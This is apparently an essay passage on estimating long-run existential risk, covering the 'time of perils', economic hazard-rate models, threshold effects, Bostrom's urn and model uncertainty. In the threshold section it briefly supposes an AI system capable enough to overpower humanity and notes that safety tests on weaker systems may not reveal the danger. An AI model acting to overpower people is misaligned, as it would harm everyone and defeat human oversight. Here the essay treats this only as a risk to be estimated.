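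Some readers online thought the argument put too much of the burden of proof on one side. Humanity's long survival shows that the risk was low for most of history. If the risk is high now, it could stay high or fall again, and one reader saw no reason to assume by default that it will stay high. Similarly, a person who survives an infection usually returns to roughly normal health, and hardly anyone repeatedly faces a one in four chance of death.

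Another reader answered that people in that position are rare partly because they soon die. Technological danger also differs from a single shock. A risk that has recently risen will probably stay high for some time if risk follows a steady trend, changes in rare jumps, or swings slowly up and down. The reader who made the comparison with illness admitted overlooking the slow swings. This exchange suggests that general analogies can't settle the matter without some account of what makes new technology dangerous.

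Engineers often make machines thousands of times more reliable, usually by studying failures and correcting their causes, but nobody could study an existential catastrophe afterwards.

### Institutions that last

*High risk, low reward* leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the time of perils, because that argument raises too many separate questions. Yet many people who expect the risk to fall rely on it. The encyclopedia entry *Duration of the time of perils* lists reasons that the researcher Carl Shulman gave in 2022. AI systems that share human goals could block threats from those that don't. Cheap local production would let industry regrow after a disaster. Lasting technology could also keep policies stable, for example if AI police enforced a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

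Shulman thinks the world will probably keep changing until it reaches a stable arrangement. This is a mechanism for a permanent fall in risk, which Sagan's appeal to wisdom lacked. But a stable arrangement isn't necessarily good. A dictatorship that used the same AI police to make its rule permanent would be an existential catastrophe. The world might also not survive the changes that come before stability.

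Confirming that such an arrangement was secure would be very hard. To have a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, it could have no more than about a one in 10 billion chance of failing each year. After a century without failure, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 3% a year, so confidence in the arrangement would have to come from understanding how it worked.

### Buying safety

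Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, offer an economic reason to expect the risk to fall. Richer societies can afford more safety and have more to lose. Their model gives the yearly hazard rate as

δ = k × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which sets how much people could consume, and x is the share of that amount they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a profitable but dangerous process or paying to detect pandemics early. The constant k sets the scale. Better technology raises the risk at a rate that depends on α, and giving up consumption lowers it at a rate that depends on β.

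A planner chooses x to balance present consumption against the chance of losing the future. When people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot, so the planner gives up none of it and the risk grows with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, and their lives become more valuable. At some point the planner gives up some consumption, and the hazard rate starts to fall. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed one for pollution.

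One simulation starts in 1949, when war between two nuclear powers first became possible. Its hazard rate reaches about 0.1% a year today and begins to fall around 2050. Even with a planner making the best choices, the chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe from today onward is only about 65%.

Whether permanent survival is possible depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling as people get richer, and the planner eventually cuts the risk fast enough for permanent survival to be possible. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow, and a catastrophe is eventually certain. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate never falls below some positive level, so a catastrophe is also eventually certain.

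The simulation uses a γ of 1.5. If γ were 1 and the other settings were the same, the planner would still have sacrificed nothing for safety by now, and the hazard rate in every year since 1949 would have been identical. An event-free record up to the present therefore can't distinguish a world with a 65% chance of permanent survival from one with no chance. Economists estimate γ from people's choices about work, saving and risk, but those choices involve ordinary gains and losses, so they are weak evidence of how much a society would give up to avoid extinction.

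The model also implies that if risk depends on the technology people already have, freezing technology keeps the hazard rate constant and above zero, which makes a catastrophe certain in the long run. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage. In the simulation, advancing technology by ten years today would raise the chance of permanent survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

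Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model, by Aschenbrenner alone, for treating consumption as the cause of the risk, when most people who worry about AI or engineered pathogens think the cause is technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers this objection because technology raises the hazard rate directly in it.

However, they still assume that β is greater than α, which means that the risk would fall if people kept their consumption fixed and spent every gain from new technology on safety. If the assumption is wrong, no safety policy can prevent a catastrophe unless consumption falls towards zero. Thorstad gives asteroid deflection as an example of how safety spending can fail. A system that could push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it, and Ord thinks developing one might increase the risk.

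Real governments also seem unlikely to behave like the planner. Every country benefits when another pays to reduce a global risk, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Ord that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, though they think the true figure is much higher if it includes the cost of safety regulations. They accept that bad enough policy could overturn their result. Their model gives a good reason why the risk could fall, but little evidence that it will.

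### When the danger lies ahead

Some hazards don't exist until technology reaches a certain threshold. Nobody could start a nuclear war in 1930, and an AI system can't overpower humanity until it is capable enough. A safe period before the threshold may therefore provide no evidence about the period after it.

A 2023 essay on AI risk illustrates this with a boat going down a river. The passengers think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign saying so after one mile. They travel the mile safely and see no sign. Their risk has risen to 10%, because they now know the waterfall exists.

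The result changes if the waterfall could be anywhere. Suppose the river is ten miles long and has a 50% chance of containing a waterfall, which is equally likely to be in any mile.

| Miles travelled without a waterfall | Chance of a waterfall somewhere ahead | Chance of one in the next mile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Each safe mile makes it less likely that there is a waterfall at all, but if there is one, it must be in one of the remaining miles. The passengers can therefore reasonably become less worried about the whole trip while becoming more worried about the next mile. A commenter on the essay objected that if the waterfall is at the very end, the passengers will have been moving away from the truth all along. That is true, but they made no mistake, because evidence that usually points the right way can still mislead in a particular case.

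A safe period is evidence against a danger only if the danger could have caused a catastrophe during that period. Suppose someone gives a 10% prior to the hypothesis that AI above a certain level of ability has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe each decade, and 90% to the hypothesis that AI poses no such danger. While AI remains below that level, both hypotheses give a safe decade a probability of 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the 10% doesn't change however many safe decades pass. For the same reason, tests on weaker systems may reveal little about stronger ones.

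A safe decade with AI above the threshold has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 and lowers the probability from 10% to 8.2%. If nobody knows whether AI was above the threshold during that decade, and both possibilities seem equally likely, the ratio is 0.9 and the probability falls to 9.1%. People can therefore disagree about whether a safe decade is reassuring only because they disagree about where the threshold is.

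Better evidence has to come from something observable before the threshold that would differ depending on which hypothesis is true. Suppose the passengers who saw no sign could hear a big waterfall from a mile away 90% of the time. If they heard nothing, their risk would fall from 10% to about 1%. For AI, the equivalent would be early signs, if there are any, of the behaviour that would make a more capable system dangerous.

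The essay also discusses a limit on how much people should expect to change their minds. A person's current estimate of a probability should equal the average of the estimates they expect to have later, so the chance that it will ever double can't be more than 50%, and the chance that it will ever rise tenfold can't be more than 10%. Someone who puts the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% should therefore be at least 90% sure that no future evidence will raise their estimate to 1%.

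This is a useful check on claims that a catastrophe won't happen, because a low estimate can hide a worrying assumption about a threshold. The essay's author had put the risk from AI by 2070 at 5%, with a 65% chance that AI systems of the relevant kind would exist by then. These figures imply a risk of only about 8% if such systems arrive. The author realised that anyone facing such a machine would be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, and soon more than doubled the original estimate.

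### Counting inventions instead of years

Exposure to risk may also depend on how many technologies people invent rather than how many years pass. Nick Bostrom compared technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls are useful or harmless, but a black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. In this analogy, the danger comes from drawing a ball, so a year without new inventions adds no risk.

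Suppose people made 1,000 important inventions in the past 200 years and will make 3,000 in the next 100. Laplace's rule gives a 67% chance of another safe century if we count years, and only 25% if we count inventions. These counts are hypothetical, and nobody has a good way to count inventions, but the example shows how accelerating research can make a safe past less reassuring.

Laplace's rule also assumes that people draw the balls at random, but they make the easier discoveries first. If later inventions tend to be more powerful, and more powerful ones are more dangerous, the early draws are a biased sample and even 25% is too optimistic.

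Trammell and Aschenbrenner include a version of the urn in their model. If two inventions carry the same total risk whether they arrive together or ten years apart, and policy does not change, faster progress brings the draws forward without changing the overall risk of drawing a black ball. Stopping progress altogether would then be the safest course, but it would make a catastrophe certain if the danger came from technologies people already had.

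A quiet century without new technology would therefore be evidence about the dangers of existing technology, but not about inventions still in the urn. One reader discussing Thorstad's argument online suggested that there may be a limit to what can be invented. If so, this source of risk would end once people had drawn every ball, but nobody knows how many are left.

### Several threats at once

A civilisation faces many hazards together, and their rates add up. Even one kind of hazard can involve many independent sources. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a world in which E people, groups or governments each control a means of ending civilisation, and each has the same chance P of using it in a given year. The chance that civilisation lasts y years is

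(1 − P)^(E × y)

If 1,000 people are able to destroy civilisation, and each has a one in a million chance of doing so in any year, civilisation has an even chance of lasting about 690 years. If cheaper technology raises the number of such people to a million, this falls to about eight months.

A safe period can become out of date very quickly in such a world. Suppose ten governments have had a means of ending civilisation for 81 years and none has used it. By the rule of three, the upper bound on P is 0.37% a year for each government. If the number of actors grows to 1,000 and P is at that bound, the catastrophe would happen after about three months on average. The record limits how dangerous each of the ten governments could have been, but it would be a poor guide to the risk from a thousand new actors even if only their number changed.

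A larger population is plausibly harder to wipe out when people's chances of survival are mostly independent, because more people would have to die. Another reader of Thorstad's argument suggested that larger populations are safer for this reason, but the reasoning fails when any one person can kill everybody, since each additional person is then another possible source of the catastrophe.

Hazards also interact. Ismam's *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains* uses Ord's estimates in a model where the world moves between states at fixed rates. One commenter on the model suggested adding states such as a great-power war, which would probably raise several other risks while it lasted. A peaceful century would then be weak evidence about how safe the same technologies would be during a war.

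Another comment was that Ord's estimates already include uncertainty about the rates, so simple compounding overstates the long-run risk, as it does with nuclear war. For example, a one in six risk this century could mean that the rate is known and constant, in which case the chance of surviving ten centuries is 16%. It could also mean that there is a one in three chance that the risk is 50% a century and a two in three chance that there is no risk. The chance of surviving ten centuries is then 67%, and one safe century would lower the estimated risk for the next from 17% to 10%.

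Adding up the known hazards leaves out those nobody has thought of. Suppose researchers could show that each of five listed hazards had no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this century. Their combined risk would be at most 1 in 2,000. If there were also a 1% chance of a catastrophe from something not on the list, the overall risk would be at most about 1.05%, and ruling out all five listed hazards would only lower it to 1%.

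Humanity's long survival puts an upper limit on the risk from unlisted natural hazards, but not on the risk from new human-made ones. According to work that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, the idea that people might cause their own extinction barely existed 300 years ago. A careful list of hazards from that time would have left out nearly all the ones that worry people most today.

### When the model decides the answer

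Uncertainty about how the hazard rate will change can outweigh all the evidence about its present level. Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez argues this in a preprint that was circulating by June 2026. The preprint shows no sign of peer review, so its exact figures deserve little weight, but its main argument is easy to check.

Sepulveda-Jimenez estimates the probability that civilisation will collapse beyond recovery within 1,000 years, using three kinds of model. The first includes a time of perils. The second, like Ismam's, has several competing risks and moves between states. In the third, the hazard rate depends on how AI capabilities and governance develop. All three use the bound on natural extinction from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues and the forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

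The median estimates range from about 1% to about 49%, a wider spread than the uncertainty within any one model. Sepulveda-Jimenez attributes almost all of this spread to the choice of model. He concludes that a single figure for such a long period mostly reflects the modeler's assumptions.

The range may exaggerate the effect somewhat. The 1% figure is labelled "post-alignment", which suggests it assumes that people have already made advanced AI safe. If so, part of the gap comes from comparing a world where advanced AI is safe with one where it may not be. The tournament forecasts could hardly have settled the matter anyway, because they concern extinction by 2100, while the models concern a broader kind of collapse over a much longer period. Sepulveda-Jimenez finds almost no evidence in the data about how the two are related.

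*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) has the same difficulty. It simulates civilisations that can collapse and recover over a thousand years. In one of its seven collapse-prone scenarios, the rate of outside disasters affects the outcome most, because exhausted resources are not the main cause of collapse there. Which danger matters most therefore depends on the choice of scenario. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, by Muñoz Morán, makes this choice easier to examine. It takes the model that Ord and Thorstad used, extends it to more complicated patterns of risk, and tests how sensitive the results are.

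The general argument does not depend on these simulations. In the three futures at the beginning of this section, the risk over ten centuries is 10% if the rate stays constant, 2% if it keeps halving and practically 100% if it keeps doubling. Over two centuries, the risks are 2%, 1.5% and 3%, respectively. The choice of model matters much less when the time horizon is short compared with the time the hazard rate takes to change. That time may be centuries for an asteroid's orbit, but if a technology can cross a threshold within a year, a safe decade may not support a confident forecast even for the next decade.
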